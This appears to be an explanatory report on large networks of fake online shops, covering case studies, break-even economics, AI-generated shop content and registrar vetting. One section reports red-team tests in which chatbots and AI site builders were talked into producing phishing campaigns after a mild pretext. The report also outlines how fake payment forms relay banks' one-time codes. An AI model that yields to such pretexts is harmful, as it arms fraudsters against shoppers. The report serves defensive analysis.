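# How search engines, ad networks and registrars fight mass-produced fake online shops

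## What is a mass-produced fake shop, and who is in a position to stop it?

A fake shop is a website that poses as an online store to steal money or card details. Some use invented names, while others, called cloned shops, copy a real retailer's name, catalogue and images. Criminal groups build both kinds from templates, by the tens of thousands, and when one shop disappears, they open another at a new web address.

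A fake shop needs a domain name, a server, visitors and, in many cases, a way to charge cards. Its operators get most of these from ordinary companies that could turn them away. A refusal hurts the operators less when they can cheaply replace what they lost, and AI tools that write the shop's code are making that cheaper.

### One shop, from domain to disappearance

*Operation Fashion Weak* (2026), by the security company Sicuranext, is a rare account of a fake shop from the inside. In 2026 an employee at one of Sicuranext's clients clicked on a link in a phishing email. The link opened a shop with a real brand's name, logo and product photos. Sicuranext's analysts traced the shop to a single server and read the server's logs from 7 July to 13 October.

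The operators first buy a domain from a registrar, a company that sells domain names. A registry runs each domain ending, such as .shop or .nl. For generic endings such as .com and .shop, both registrars and registries work under contracts with ICANN, the body that accredits registrars. The shop in the phishing email used the brand's own name with one or two letters swapped for look-alikes, such as an "l" for an "i" or a "c" for an "o". At the moment of sale, a registrar can see that name, the buyer's contact details, the means of payment and any other names the same customer holds, but the shop itself does not exist yet. A registry usually knows less about the buyer, but it can look across every name under its ending, whichever registrar sold it. Either company can later suspend the domain, which makes the site unreachable at that address.

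Next the operators fill a template. On Sicuranext's server they repeated one routine hundreds of times: they created an empty site, pasted in a copy of a master template, imported its database, changed the web address there, and requested the certificate that puts a padlock in the browser. The fastest builds took less than 15 minutes. The operators pasted the current payment-site template 336 times and its predecessor 421 times. Much of the code came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. The payment sites ran on WooCommerce, an add-on that turns the free publishing software WordPress into a store. Nobody can stop a criminal from copying free software, but a company that rents out ready-made storefronts can see the catalogue and close the account. When Sicuranext checked 569 of the operation's hostnames on 13 October, 211 still showed a storefront, and an e-commerce platform had already suspended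 another 89.

The shop also needs a host, the company that rents out the server. In principle, a host can find out more than anyone else in the chain. Its server may hold files like those in Sicuranext's archive, where the same template appears under the names of 71 unrelated brands. In practice, many hosts do not look inside their customers' servers until somebody complains, and complaints may not reach them. Operators often put a network such as Cloudflare in front of the server, so an outsider who looks up the shop finds Cloudflare's address and has to ask who is behind it. Defenders benefit when many shops share a few addresses. Malwarebytes' *Inside a network of 20,000+ fake shops* traced all of that network's domains to just 36 IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet.

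Fake shops usually get their customers through ad networks and search engines. An ad network knows who pays for an ad, what it promises and where it leads, but it may be misled by cloaking, in which operators show the network's reviewers a harmless page and the intended victims the fraudulent one. A search engine reads the pages it lists and can drop a bad one from its results, but operators have found a way around that too. Recorded Future's *The Purchase Scam Tactic Headed for the World Cup* describes a scheme in which they hack legitimate websites and use those sites' places in the search results to draw in buyers. The fake shop itself never appears in the results, so the search engine can only remove a page on the hacked site. This is a form of search poisoning, the manipulation of rankings so that harmful pages reach searchers. Neither ad networks nor search engines were involved in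 the case of Sicuranext's client, where the lure came by email and the client's email filter raised the alarm.

To take card payments, a shop needs an acquirer, the bank or payment firm that opens the account that receives the money. The acquirer sees the merchant's application papers, its pattern of sales and, some weeks later, disputes from angry buyers. It can close the account, and one closure may hurt many shops. Recorded Future's *Brand impersonation, online ads, and malicious merchants help purchase scam network* links 71 probable scam sites to only twelve shared merchant accounts. The operators Sicuranext described did not need an acquirer at the checkout. Their payment plug-in collected the details of almost 10,000 cards, sent them to the operators, and showed shoppers a payment failure message. No sale took place, so no acquirer had a merchant account to close, and the bank that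 issued the card would have had no warning until somebody tried to use the stolen number.

Operators of a fake shop lose little when they abandon a domain, because they can keep the same store and give it a new address. The security firm CloudSEK watched one shoe store, number 183272 on its store-building platform, appear on 75 different domains between April and November 2026. Sixty-two of those domains appeared in October and November alone, according to ThreatRoundup's *91 New Fake Shops a Day* (2026). A registrar that suspends one of those domains removes an address but not the store. A chokepoint is a service that many shops need and cannot quickly get elsewhere. Every fake shop needs a domain, but domains are a poor chokepoint because they are easy to replace.

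### What the shop does to its buyers

Companies rarely refuse a paying customer on suspicion alone. They act when a contract or a law gives them grounds, and which company has grounds depends on what the shop does to its buyers.

Some fake shops charge the customer's card and send nothing. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* calls this a purchase scam and ties it to fraudulent merchant accounts. The victim authorises a real payment for goods that do not exist, and the payment page itself may be genuine. Silent Push, a security company, found fake shops with working Google Pay buttons, whose operators could make their money by not shipping anything. A registrar or host that inspects such a site on its first day may see what looks like a small store with good prices. The fraud becomes clear when the goods don't arrive, and the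 acquirer learns of it before the registrar or host does, through disputed payments. By then the shop may have been selling for weeks.

A technician can identify a shop that harvests card details within minutes of its opening, without waiting for a victim, because the checkout form sends what the shopper types to a server that belongs to no payment company. Collecting card numbers under a false name is also phishing, one of the few harms that ICANN's contracts define as DNS abuse and require registrars and registries to act on. Ordinary failure to deliver goods is not on that list. A registrar can therefore be obliged to act against one shop but not another with the same template and stolen photographs, depending on where each sends the card number.

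A trademark's owner can tell whether a handbag is counterfeit and whether its seller has a licence, which a host cannot judge from a photograph. The owner can then complain to the host, the search engine or the ad network. A retailer whose shop has been cloned has similar grounds for complaint, even if the clone has no goods at all, because the clone copies the retailer's name and pictures. Sansec's *GorgonAgora* (2026), a study of more than 4,800 cloned shops by an e-commerce security firm, calls trademark and copyright takedowns "usually straightforward" once somebody has identified the clone. But the retailer has to find each copy, and a shop with an invented name and generic goods may have no brand owner to complain about it.

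Fake shops are hardest to act against when they send something other than what the buyer ordered. One network sent cheap sunglasses to a buyer who had ordered a blazer. Any parcel gives the seller a tracking number and proof of delivery to use against the buyer's complaint, and the acquirer then has to judge a dispute about quality. A registrar that receives the same complaint has even less evidence to tell fraud from a disappointing purchase.

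### BogusBazaar

The network behind the sunglasses did several of these things at once. *BogusBazaar* (Marx, 2024) describes what the German security firm SRLabs learned about the group, which had run fake shops on more than 75,000 domains, about 22,500 of them active in April 2024. The shops mostly offered brand-name shoes and clothing at low prices. Since 2021 they had taken more than a million orders worth more than 50 million dollars in total, and SRLabs counted over 850,000 victims, most of them in Western Europe and the United States.

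The group often stole from the same shopper twice. A fake payment page first collected the shopper's contact and card details. The shopper then saw an error message and landed on a working payment page, where PayPal, Stripe or a card processor handled a real charge. Most victims received nothing, and a few received cheap counterfeits. A defender who examined the first page had clear evidence of phishing, while the payment firm behind the second saw a merchant with an unusual number of complaints.

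Marx compares the organisation to a franchise. A core team wrote the software, set up the servers and adapted the WordPress plug-ins, but ran only a few shops itself. Franchisees, a large part of them from China, managed the rest day to day on the shared equipment. According to heise online's *BogusBazaar*, which draws on reporting in the newspaper *Die Zeit*, the group presented itself in China as a legitimate foreign trade company and advertised for programmers and data-entry clerks. Employees earned 350 to 700 euros a month, and managers received bonuses of several hundred thousand euros. Training manuals used screenshots to explain how to set up a shop.

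This division of labour limits the effect of most refusals by a single company. If an acquirer blocked a payment page, the operators could replace it without changing the storefront. If a registrar suspended a domain, the core team could use its tools to deploy a new shop quickly. The group also preferred expired domains that still had a good reputation with Google, which its shops then inherited. One previous owner told *Die Zeit* that she could do nothing about the shop at her old address. A registrar that screened new purchases for misspelt brand names would have missed such domains. The servers were a more promising target because a typical one held about 200 shops and a few held more than 500. Most of the servers were in the United States, within reach of American courts.

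The 50 million dollars is the value of orders, many of which never led to a payment. heise online reports more than 100,000 "attempted orders" from Germany alone. Marx says the direct loss was lower than the order volume, but that later misuse of the stolen cards would add an amount nobody has measured. SRLabs found a database of 476,000 card numbers with names, addresses and security codes. This is firm evidence of large-scale theft, although a stolen card number is not in itself a financial loss.

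### DoppelCart

nebty's *DoppelCart*, published in September 2026, described a larger network than BogusBazaar, which had been the usual example of a large fake-shop network for two years. nebty is a German company that finds and removes imitations of its clients' brands, so it profits from public alarm about them, but it published its full database, where retailers can look themselves up. The investigation began when its analysts, while removing fake shops for different clients, kept finding the same patterns at the same providers. With the help of urlscan, a public archive of website scans, they connected several thousand domains and then many more.

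*Fakeshop-Netzwerk* (Frank, 2026) reports a final count of 118,996 distinct domains. nebty's database held 119,012 confirmed entries on 5 September, before the analysts merged addresses with and without "www". Of the distinct domains, 118,787 ended in .shop, which was 2.72 per cent of the 4,361,908 .shop domains in nebty's data. A single fraud network had become a visible share of the business for the registry that runs .shop and the registrars that sold the names.

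*119,000 Fake Shops Are Mimicking Real Brands to Steal Card Details* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) counts 44,182 copied brands. The median brand had two copies, while SodaStream, Daniel Wellington and a handful of others had more than thirty each. This spread matters for any defence that relies on brand owners, because a small retailer with two clones may have no staff to look for them and may first learn of them from defrauded shoppers who want their money back. The fake checkout sent shoppers who had problems to the real brand's support address.

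The shops varied, but they shared much of their software. Ninety-six per cent of the confirmed shops had identical build files, the packaged code that a browser loads to display the store, and they used 27 e-commerce backends, the systems that hold catalogues and orders. Malwarebytes' *More than 100,000 fake stores are out to steal your card details* (2026) gives both figures, citing the news site BleepingComputer.

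Many banks confirm an online payment by sending the customer a one-time code, which stops a thief who has only the card number. DoppelCart's payment pages captured these codes too, because they sent everything the shopper typed to the criminals' servers in real time. Sansec described the same trick in GorgonAgora, a network with a very similar design. A fake payment form, made to look like one from the payment company Stripe, sends each keystroke to the operators, who start their own transaction with the card. When the bank asks for confirmation, they pass the request through the fake form to the shopper, who expects such a request and answers it. The bank receives the correct code and approves the payment.

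IntelFusions' *Fake shop network behind card theft passes 250,000 sites* (2026) reported that by November the security company Recorded Future had identified about 261,700 domains that it judged likely to belong to DoppelCart. New shops had peaked in June and July and dropped sharply in August. Roughly 40 per cent of the sites that Recorded Future had seen before 17 October were still online. In September, more than 105,000 of nebty's 119,000 domains had been online, but the two companies were looking at different sets of domains, so the difference in percentages doesn't measure how many shops defenders closed in between. From mid-May the operators moved more than 100,000 pages to a network routed through a Georgian provider and kept the branding intact, which showed how little they depended on any one supplier.

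Published figures for the size of such networks do not all measure the same thing, though headlines tend to rank the networks by them. nebty lists its own count beside those of other security companies, including CTM360 and Netcraft, and warns that the periods and methods differ.

| Network | Counted by | Size | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoppelCart | nebty, September 2026 | about 119,000 domains | domains that share technical traits |
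| DoppelCart | Recorded Future, November 2026 | about 261,700 domains | domains judged likely to belong |
| BogusBazaar | SRLabs, 2024 | more than 75,000 domains | several years; about 22,500 active in April 2024 |
| FraudWear | CTM360, 2026 | more than 30,000 domains | all domains over time; about 8,000 active at once |
| Fibergrid | Netcraft, April 2026 | 16,700 shops | active shops on connected hosting |

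None of these figures counts victims, and ThaiCERT's *DoppelCart Fake Online Store Network Uses More Than 119,000 Domains* (2026) makes this explicit for DoppelCart. Where both numbers exist, the ratio of victims to shops is surprisingly low. BogusBazaar had 850,000 victims, or about eleven per domain over three years, and the server that Sicuranext examined yielded fewer than ten cards for each of its thousand-odd sites. These averages hide a few busy shops and many that hardly anyone visited. Still, they suggest that a single fake shop earns little and that the operators depend on being able to open the next one for almost nothing.

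It is also uncertain whether DoppelCart is one gang. Researchers assign a shop to a network by its technical traces. Bolster's *One Kit, Two Industries* links boot shops to sleepwear shops through a string of sixteen characters. Such traces identify a common kit, but kits can pass from one group to another. Sicuranext found more than one criminal group fighting over the server it studied, each breaking into the other's work, and nebty says that shared traits don't establish who the operators are. Recorded Future has somewhat stronger evidence of a connection. About half of a recent sample of DoppelCart pages carried rules for routing payments, mostly with Chinese names, and the lists of website numbers inside those rules were identical from page to page, as if every shop drew on one central list. This suggests a common back office, though it could serve many separate crews, as BogusBazaar's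 core team did.

### What the official figures count

Police statistics measure losses more directly, though they do not isolate fake shops. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which summarises complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts losses from "non-payment/non-delivery" at $503,373,587, from 56,478 complaints. This category covers both buyers who never received goods they paid for and sellers who were never paid for goods they shipped, and it includes deals between private individuals as well as purchases from websites. The report counts counterfeits separately, with 2,386 complaints and about $27 million in losses. It also has a separate category for credit card and check fraud, with 18,774 complaints and about $283 million in losses, which presumably includes some victims of card-harvesting shops.

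The average loss per complaint in the non-payment/non-delivery category is about $8,900, while the average BogusBazaar order was worth about $50. Somebody who loses $50 on a pair of shoes has little reason to report it to the FBI, so the category probably misses most victims of fake shops and includes many larger frauds that involved no shop.

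## What does cheap generation change in the economics of a fake shop?

A fake shop that earns little has to recover its costs before somebody shuts it down. Generative AI, software that produces code, text and images on request, makes the shop cheaper to build. How much this helps the operators depends on their other costs.

### A break-even model

Let F be the fixed cost of one shop. It consists of the domain, the building work, and the accounts that the operators lose when a company catches them, such as an advertising account or a merchant account. The shop's earnings have to cover F:

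daily profit = visits × (share who pay × money kept per payer − cost per visit)

break-even time = F ÷ daily profit

Suppose, for illustration, that a fake shop gets 100 visits a day and 1 per cent of visitors pay. The operators keep $50 from each payer after fees, refunds and disputed payments, and they spend $0.30 per visit, mostly on advertising. An average visit then brings in $0.50, which is $0.20 more than it costs, so the shop makes $20 a day.

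| Shop | Fixed cost | Daily profit | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 domain, $200 of building work | $205 | $20 | 10.25 days |
| $5 domain, $2 of building work | $7 | $20 | 0.35 days |
| The same, plus $100 of lost accounts | $107 | $20 | 5.35 days |
| The same, but each visit costs $0.50 | $107 | $0 | never |

Cheaper building cuts a shop's break-even time from more than ten days to about eight hours, so an operator could lose the shop on its second day and still make a profit. Counting the $100 of lost accounts raises the break-even time again, to more than five days. Even free building would shorten that by only another tenth of a day.

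Operators pay for every visit, so a cheap build cannot make up for expensive traffic. In the example, 1 per cent of visitors pay and the operators keep $50 from each, so they can afford at most $0.50 a visit. Raising the cost of a visit from $0.30 to $0.40 halves the daily profit and doubles the break-even time. At $0.50 the shop never recovers its build cost, however small that was. The same happens at $0.30 if only 0.6 per cent of visitors pay, or if refunds and disputes leave the operators with $30 per payer.

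Building costs matter most for shops with few visitors. Suppose a clone of a small brand gets ten visits a day and makes $2 a day from them. It would take more than three months to break even if the building work cost $200, but only three and a half days if it cost $2. Cheap building should therefore draw operators towards brands that were once too obscure to copy. In *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers*, McCarty Carino (2026) describes nearly buying from a clone of Davines, an Italian hair-care brand, and quotes an analyst at Silent Push who sees the same shift towards smaller companies. DoppelCart's long list of copied brands also fits the pattern. But if each small clone cost its operators $100 in accounts, it would take almost two months to break even, so they would have to share accounts among many shops.

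### What building costs with and without AI

*VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025) gives some evidence on whether $2 is a realistic price. It examined 40 website builders with AI features for Gen Digital, the company that sells Norton and Avast security software. Paid plans ran from $0.50 to $500 a month, and many builders had a free tier. Using only free versions, the analysts made convincing imitations of TikTok and two cryptocurrency exchanges, but these were only designs. A working scam site also has to collect something from its visitors, which requires a paid plan or further work with another AI tool.

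DoubleVerify, which sells checks on online advertising, investigated a network of more than 200 AI-generated sites that made their money from advertisers rather than shoppers. The operators spent less than $2.25 on each article page, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026). At that rate, a shop with 100 separately generated product pages could cost up to $225, about as much as the hand-built shop in the example. The $2 shop is plausible if the operator generates one design and fills it from an existing catalogue.

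Template networks were already making a similar saving without AI. An operator who spreads $200 of work over 100 copies pays $2 for each, the same saving as in the table. The labour of making each copy adds little, since the quarter of an hour that Sicuranext's operators needed would cost between half a euro and about one euro at BogusBazaar's wages and a 160-hour month. The wages and the building time come from two different groups, but they suggest that a large network had almost no building cost left for AI to remove.

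The history also supports the sceptics. BogusBazaar was taking orders in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. DoppelCart cloned real retailers, which ordinary copying software can do. Criminals without a template could also buy help on a dark-web market that, according to Recorded Future, lets them set up new scam shops quickly.

The saving is larger for a newcomer with no template, no staff and no coding skills. Charles Henderson of the security firm Coalfire told McCarty Carino that such a person once had to learn the trade or hire someone who knew it. "It's the same scam," he said, but cheaper to run on a broader scale. Nobody has counted these newcomers, and the usual methods would tend to miss them because researchers find networks through the traces that shops have in common. A person who generates three shops with no shared traces may never appear in a network count.

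Merchant accounts are a separate expense. Recorded Future's *Purchase Scams* (2026) tracked 1,800 of them across 2,500 scam shops in the first half of 2026, or about one account for every 1.4 shops. In the smaller network described earlier, 71 sites shared twelve. Sharing makes accounts cheaper for each shop. If ten shops split a $100 loss, each breaks even in less than a day. Operators use invented businesses to get accounts. AI may help with this too, for instance by forging papers, but a convincing storefront alone does not get them past an acquirer's checks.

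### Traces of AI in the code

Netcraft, which sells the detection and removal of fraudulent sites, looks for signs of AI in their code. A coding assistant may leave behind a to-do list or emojis, which human programmers seldom type. Netcraft said in 2025 that it had found about 100,000 AI-generated sites imitating almost 200 brands. That total covers all kinds of phishing, so it is not a count of fake shops. According to BABL AI's *AI Tools Fuel Surge in Realistic Fake Websites, Experts Warn*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, detected AI-generated sites made up only 6 to 7 per cent of phishing attempts worldwide.

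Emojis are weak evidence, but some operators leave parts of their conversation with the AI on the page. Netcraft found leftover prompts, some with the model's warnings, on pages that steal cryptocurrency logins. Two years earlier, SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that criminals running fake shops were using language models to reword product descriptions taken from Amazon and other sites, and that pieces of the prompts had ended up in the text.

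Counting these traces gives only a minimum for the number of shops built with AI, because careful operators delete them. Defenders also cannot use them to prove that a shop is fraudulent, since honest developers use the same assistants. Nor do the traces show that AI caused the growth in fake shops. The headline of Netcraft's *Black Friday Gets a Fakeover* (2024) links language models to a 110 per cent rise in fake stores between August and October 2024. But fake shops multiply before Black Friday anyway, and tens of thousands of the stores ran on one e-commerce platform, SHOPYY, which would have made them easy to set up with or without AI.

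Fake-shop operators can also combine AI with templates. The operators Sicuranext studied could reuse DeepSeek-generated code in hundreds of shops.

### Invented shopkeepers

Generated pictures and stories affect the share of visitors who pay and the price they accept. In *Scores of online resellers are using AI to fool customers*, an ABC News report, Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) identified dozens of shops that used AI images and videos to pose as struggling craftsmen or family businesses. A musician in Illinois bought flat caps from a supposed hatmaker retiring after 53 years, and added a tip. The caps came from China and disappointed him. At least three shops, named after a George, a Henry and a Walter, used much the same story. In four nearly identical videos, different middle-aged men read the same script in what looked like the same garage. The reporters relied on experts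 and online detection tools to establish that AI had made the material. They also visited the address one lamp shop gave, on one of New York's most expensive streets, and found no sign that the shop had ever been there.

The Associated Press (2026) found two "family" clothing shops that sold many of the same sweaters with identical stock photographs. One claimed to date from 1972, but someone in China had registered both domains the previous November. The article gives strong evidence of deception but weaker evidence that the shops used AI. One shop's advertisement carried a disclaimer that the people in its photographs were models, and the article's remarks about AI images come from a marketing professor describing the wider trend.

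*Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, describes seven social media accounts featuring people who appeared to be AI-generated. One account first showed a boy selling cardigans, then a man selling inflatables with a similar sad story. The inflatables site also sold the boy's cardigans.

Many of these sellers send something, which makes the fraud harder to prove. One seller who answered ABC News defended the quality of its goods but ignored a question about whether its retiring craftsman existed.

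If a touching story raised the share of visitors who buy from 1 to 1.5 per cent, the illustrative shop would make $45 a day instead of $20. With lost accounts included, it would break even in 2.4 days rather than 5.35. It could also afford to pay up to $0.75 a visit for advertising, and so could outbid honest shops. None of the three investigations measured how many visitors bought, so the size of this effect is a guess. But persuading more visitors to buy may matter more to an established network than cheaper site building, because the network has already cut its building costs and still pays for every visitor.

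The model leaves out the harm such shops do to other people. Deanna Newman, who runs a real online jewellery shop in Ontario called C'est La Vie, told the Associated Press that several fake shops had used its name. Customers of the fake shops complained to her, and the bad reviews hurt her sales. The fraudsters had also invented a son who had died, and one customer offered Newman condolences.

### Will an AI site builder refuse?

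The companies that run AI models and site builders could keep building costs up by turning fraudsters away. Guardio Labs' *VibeScamming* (2025) tested how well three of their tools block such users. Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, posed as a beginner and asked ChatGPT, Claude and the site builder Lovable for a complete phishing campaign. Lovable was the easiest to misuse. The test covered phishing rather than shops, and the developers have since replaced the models, so the results are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

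The Gen analysts had a similar experience with the free builders. They pasted in prompts written by another AI, and in most cases the first attempt worked. Reuters, which has no security product to sell, also found weak defences in 2025. For the special report *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, its reporters asked six chatbots for emails that would defraud elderly people. Five of them, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly refused when the reporters stated that purpose openly, but all five gave in after mild persuasion or a simple pretext.

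Refusing harmful requests is harder still with shops. An honest merchant and a fraudster may type the same request for a lamp shop, because the fraud lies in what happens after the customer pays. A site builder has more evidence when a request names a well-known brand, or when the finished page sends card numbers to an unfamiliar server, so it has reason to inspect the site as well as the request. Lovable now does this with Guardio's software, which scans every site its customers create. According to CTech, Lovable can block a harmful site before it goes online. Guardio supplied this scanner after exposing a weakness in Lovable, so an independent test would be more convincing than Guardio's own account.

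Builders can also act after a site is published. Rubín and colleagues contacted twelve of them about malicious sites and praised several, including Lovable, for quick bans. But an operator loses little money from a ban if the site was free. Some builders also supply a free web address under their own domain, so the operator doesn't have to buy one. The security company Trend Micro points out that visitors may trust such an address because they know the platform. It found 43 pages with fake "prove you are human" checks on Lovable's addresses and 52 on those of Vercel, a hosting company.

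An operator can avoid a builder's checks by downloading the design and hosting it elsewhere, which many builders allow. Operators can also generate the shop on their own machines with models such as those DeepSeek publishes, so that no company sees the requests. Checks at the popular builders may stop beginners, who gain the most from cheap generation, but they would do little to stop a group that has its own servers and programmers.

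### What the growth figures count

If cheap generation has changed the business, there should be more fake shops. Gen Digital's *Threat Intelligence, January to June 2026* (2026) reports 114.2 million blocked "e-shop scam attacks" in the first half of the year, 109 per cent more than in the previous six months. Each blocked attack is roughly one time Gen's software kept a customer away from a fake shop, so one busy shop can account for thousands. The total also depends on who Gen's customers are. *Trust is becoming the attack surface* (2026) gives their number as nearly 500 million and states that the results reflect the company's products and the countries where it sells them.

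The increase came even though the earlier half-year included Christmas. SecurityBrief US reported that Gen blocked more than 45 million fake-shop attacks in the last quarter of 2025, over half of that year's total. The 2025 total was therefore at most about 90 million, and Gen blocked more than that in the first six months of 2026. Some of the rise may come from better detection. Gen acknowledges this for fake technical support but does not say whether it applies to shops.

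More than 10 million of the attacks Gen blocked, about 9 per cent of the total, came from a single shop template, which operators put on .click domains and promoted with online advertisements. Its success owed more to this advertising than to new designs. Lagonsin (2026), in *Fake shop scams more than double in first half of 2026*, calls the template FakeShop and notes that fraudsters can reuse such a design for many brands instead of building each site from scratch.

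*Holiday scams* (Bever, 2025) reports that Gen blocked almost 260,000 fake-shop domains in October and November 2025, about four times as many as in the same season a year earlier. Many of the shops ran on commercial platforms such as Shopify. Some were nearly identical pages for a single product, such as "intelligent reading glasses" or a "designer wine glass", with the same layout and trust badges. Bever writes that Gen "did not confirm AI built stores" among the shops, so the report does not show that AI caused the increase.

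The highest estimate of AI use comes from Scamwise, which offers a free tool for checking suspicious websites. Users submitted more than 250,000 shopping sites between March and October 2026, and the tool flagged more than 100,000 of them as definite or likely scams. According to The Atlanta Focal's *AI Is Making Fake Online Stores Harder to Spot This Holiday Season* (2026), 74 per cent of the flagged shops used AI-generated content. Some of these shops may have used AI only for their product descriptions and a copied template for everything else. Honest shops also use AI for descriptions and pictures, and without a comparable percentage for them, it is hard to tell whether scam shops use it more.

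Scamwise's other figures need similar care. It says users reported a previously unseen scam shop about every three minutes. That makes roughly 118,000 shops over eight months, so the figure is approximately the main total restated as a rate. It measures how often people submit sites, not how often criminals open them. Scamwise also found that 40 per cent of the flagged shops were less than 90 days old. But Scamwise's *Online Scam Storefronts Are the #1 Thing People Check* (2026) lists a domain's age among the tool's strongest signals, so the software is more likely to flag young shops. The same page says, without naming a source, that industry detections of fake websites grew about 47-fold in a year.

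Banks measure the money lost to scams rather than the number of fake websites. Which? cites data from UK Finance, which represents British banks, showing record losses of £118.1 million to purchase scams in 2025. This category includes any online purchase that never arrived or was very different from what the buyer expected. The losses would rise if scammers advertised better, as well as if fake shops became cheaper to build.

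Together, these counts are strong evidence that shoppers encountered more fake shops in late 2025 and 2026 than before. The evidence that cheap generation was the main cause is much weaker, because copied templates and more advertising could also explain the growth.

### What AI adds to a template

A template's most important limitation is its lack of variety. DoppelCart's shops had build files in common, so a security product that recognises those files can block every shop that contains them. Generated shops need not share files, wording or layout. *The Dark Side of AI*, by the security company Sophos, demonstrates this with an automated system that produced hundreds of different websites, including a perfume shop and a tea shop, with matching social media advertisements. The Amazon descriptions that Netcraft found had been reworded for a similar purpose, to hide the copying from software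 that looks for duplicate text.

Generated pictures also defeat image searches. Which? exposed one shop's reviews by searching for the reviewers' photographs and finding them elsewhere online under different names. A newly generated face has no earlier copies to find. Retailers also have no copyright to enforce in generated product pictures, and trademark complaints apply to only some shops. Scamwise says only about a quarter of the fake shops it identified in June 2026 imitated or counterfeited a specific brand.

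Before generative AI, somebody had to write a fake shop's reviews. Dabo (2026), in *AI-driven scam stores put retailers on alert*, reports a warning from Mastercard that scam merchants now generate them. The builders that Gen studied can also reproduce a site in several languages, so an operator can open the same shop in a new country without hiring anyone who speaks the language. In the model, this brings more visits for almost no extra fixed cost, although the operator still has to pay for advertising there.

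The largest operations have made little use of this variety. DoppelCart's files were nearly all the same, and Gen's most frequently blocked shop was a single repeated design. In the model, operators gain little by making a shop unique if a copied one usually stays open past its break-even time, which may explain the repetition. They would gain much more if defenders began to recognise templates within hours, because a distinctive shop would then outlive a copied one. Better template matching could therefore lead operators to vary their shops more, which would make the matching less effective.

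Operators can generate a different name, pictures and code for each shop, but the shops may still share a server or a merchant account. Defenders who can see those connections can link the shops even if they look different.

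## Does vetting buyers of domain names prevent fake shops?

A registrar can sometimes link fake shops to each other before any of them opens, because it knows which customer is buying the names. After the Danish registry tightened its identity checks in 2017, suspected scam shops under .dk fell by 85 per cent in about four months. It is less clear whether vetting reduces the total number of fake shops, since a rejected buyer can try another registrar or another domain ending.

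### What a registrar can check at the moment of sale

Registrars can confirm that a buyer's email address and phone number work, or ask for proof of identity. They can check how the buyer pays, how old the account is and how many names the buyer wants at once. They can also compare each name with a list of well-known brands. Registrars also decide who may use their API, which lets a customer's software buy names automatically.

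In *INFERMAL* (2025), Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues tested whether registrars check buyers' details and the names they want to buy. They opened accounts, some with deliberately faulty details, and put suspicious names in the shopping basket without paying. Of the 31 registrars in their results, 26 emailed the buyer to confirm the email address, but only six checked that the phone number worked. Seven detected a postal code that was too short. Two refused to sell names such as "facebook-login-page", though one of these still let an older account put such names in the basket. Another finding was that one registrar displayed an automatic description recommending "facebook-login-page" for a "secure and official login page for Facebook users".

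A brand filter can't catch shops with invented names, and would need a very long list to cover every brand DoppelCart copied. Limits on automated buying apply whatever the name is. Sixteen of the registrars offered an API without conditions, and twelve let software buy names. Four let software open new accounts, which could get around a limit of one discounted name per customer. GoDaddy, the largest registrar, has since restricted part of its API to customers who hold at least 50 domains.

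### The INFERMAL study

These tests were part of a larger ICANN-funded study of why phishers prefer certain registrars and domain endings. The researchers narrowed 534,000 web addresses, published by three phishing blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024, down to 14,474 domains that criminals had apparently bought for phishing. To exclude hacked sites, they kept only domains that were at most 90 days old when they reached a blocklist and that a registrar or registry suspended within a month. For comparison, they drew about 15,400 benign domains from 19 million registered in the same period. They collected 73 features of the registrars and endings, including prices, payment methods, identity rules and the time to suspension.

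On average the phishing names cost $4.71 and the benign names $8.62, according to ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025).

The first of two regression models compares 1,066 combinations of a registrar and a domain ending. It estimates how the number of phishing names differs with each feature, with the other features held constant. If a feature is present, the model multiplies the expected number of phishing names by e^b, where b is the feature's coefficient. For API access, b is about 1.61 and e^1.61 is about 5, so registrars with API access had about five times as many phishing names as otherwise similar registrars without it. ICANN quotes this as a 401 per cent increase.

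The second model looks at individual domains and estimates the odds that a name belongs to the phishing group rather than the benign one.

| Feature of the registrar or ending | Difference in the number of phishing names | Difference in the odds that a name is for phishing |
|---|---|---|
| API access | +401% | not significant |
| Each dollar of discount | +49% | +1.3% |
| Each dollar off the ordinary price | about +7% | not significant |
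| Free web hosting | +88% | not significant |
| Accepts cryptocurrency | +30% | not significant |
| Accepts bank transfers | −74% | not significant |
| Restrictions on who may buy | −63% | −19% |
| Checks email or phone before the sale | −70% | not significant |
| Free security certificate | −81% | not significant |
| Slower suspension | almost none | not significant |

Only discounts and restrictions stand out in both models. Honest customers also like APIs and low prices, so these features do not clearly separate them from criminals. The first model also leaves out registrar size. Large registrars sell more names of every kind, so if they are also more likely to offer an API, their size may explain part of the fivefold difference.

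The result for free certificates is a good reason not to read these percentages as causal effects. Registrars that gave certificates away had 81 per cent fewer phishing names, but a free certificate would hardly deter a phisher. Those registrars probably differ in a way the model does not capture. ICANN warns that the 401 per cent figure is a correlation and does not show what would happen if a registrar closed its API.

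The 49 per cent figure is often presented misleadingly. In the summary of their study, Nosyk and colleagues apply it to every dollar off the registration fee, but in the model it applies to advertised discounts. The 63 per cent figure for restrictions covers 14 kinds of rule, from requiring identity documents to reserving domain endings for local residents or members of a profession, so it does not measure the effect of identity checks alone. ICANN adds that such measures did not appear to deter honest buyers, although Nosyk and colleagues thought they might.

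The speed of suspension made almost no difference to where phishers bought their names. The researchers reported 768 phishing names to 22 registrars, and those names stayed up for an average of 70 minutes after they reached a blocklist, compared with 61 minutes for names the researchers did not report. An hour may be enough to collect valuable passwords, so a phisher has little reason to look for a slower registrar. But the researchers had excluded every name that still worked after a month, so they could not measure the appeal of a registrar that never acts.

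All of this evidence concerns phishing, so it applies to fake shops only by inference. The inference is reasonable for shops that harvest card numbers, since they are phishing sites themselves, and any large network of fake shops also needs cheap names in bulk. The inference is weaker for how fast names are suspended, because a shop that pays to attract visitors may need days to recover its costs.

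A higher price would affect low-earning shops most. If each name cost $3.91 more (the difference between the two averages), the shop in the earlier example that makes $20 a day would need about five more hours to break even. A little-visited clone that makes $2 a day would need about two more days. Higher prices would therefore do most to discourage the copying of small brands.

### Cheap names in bulk

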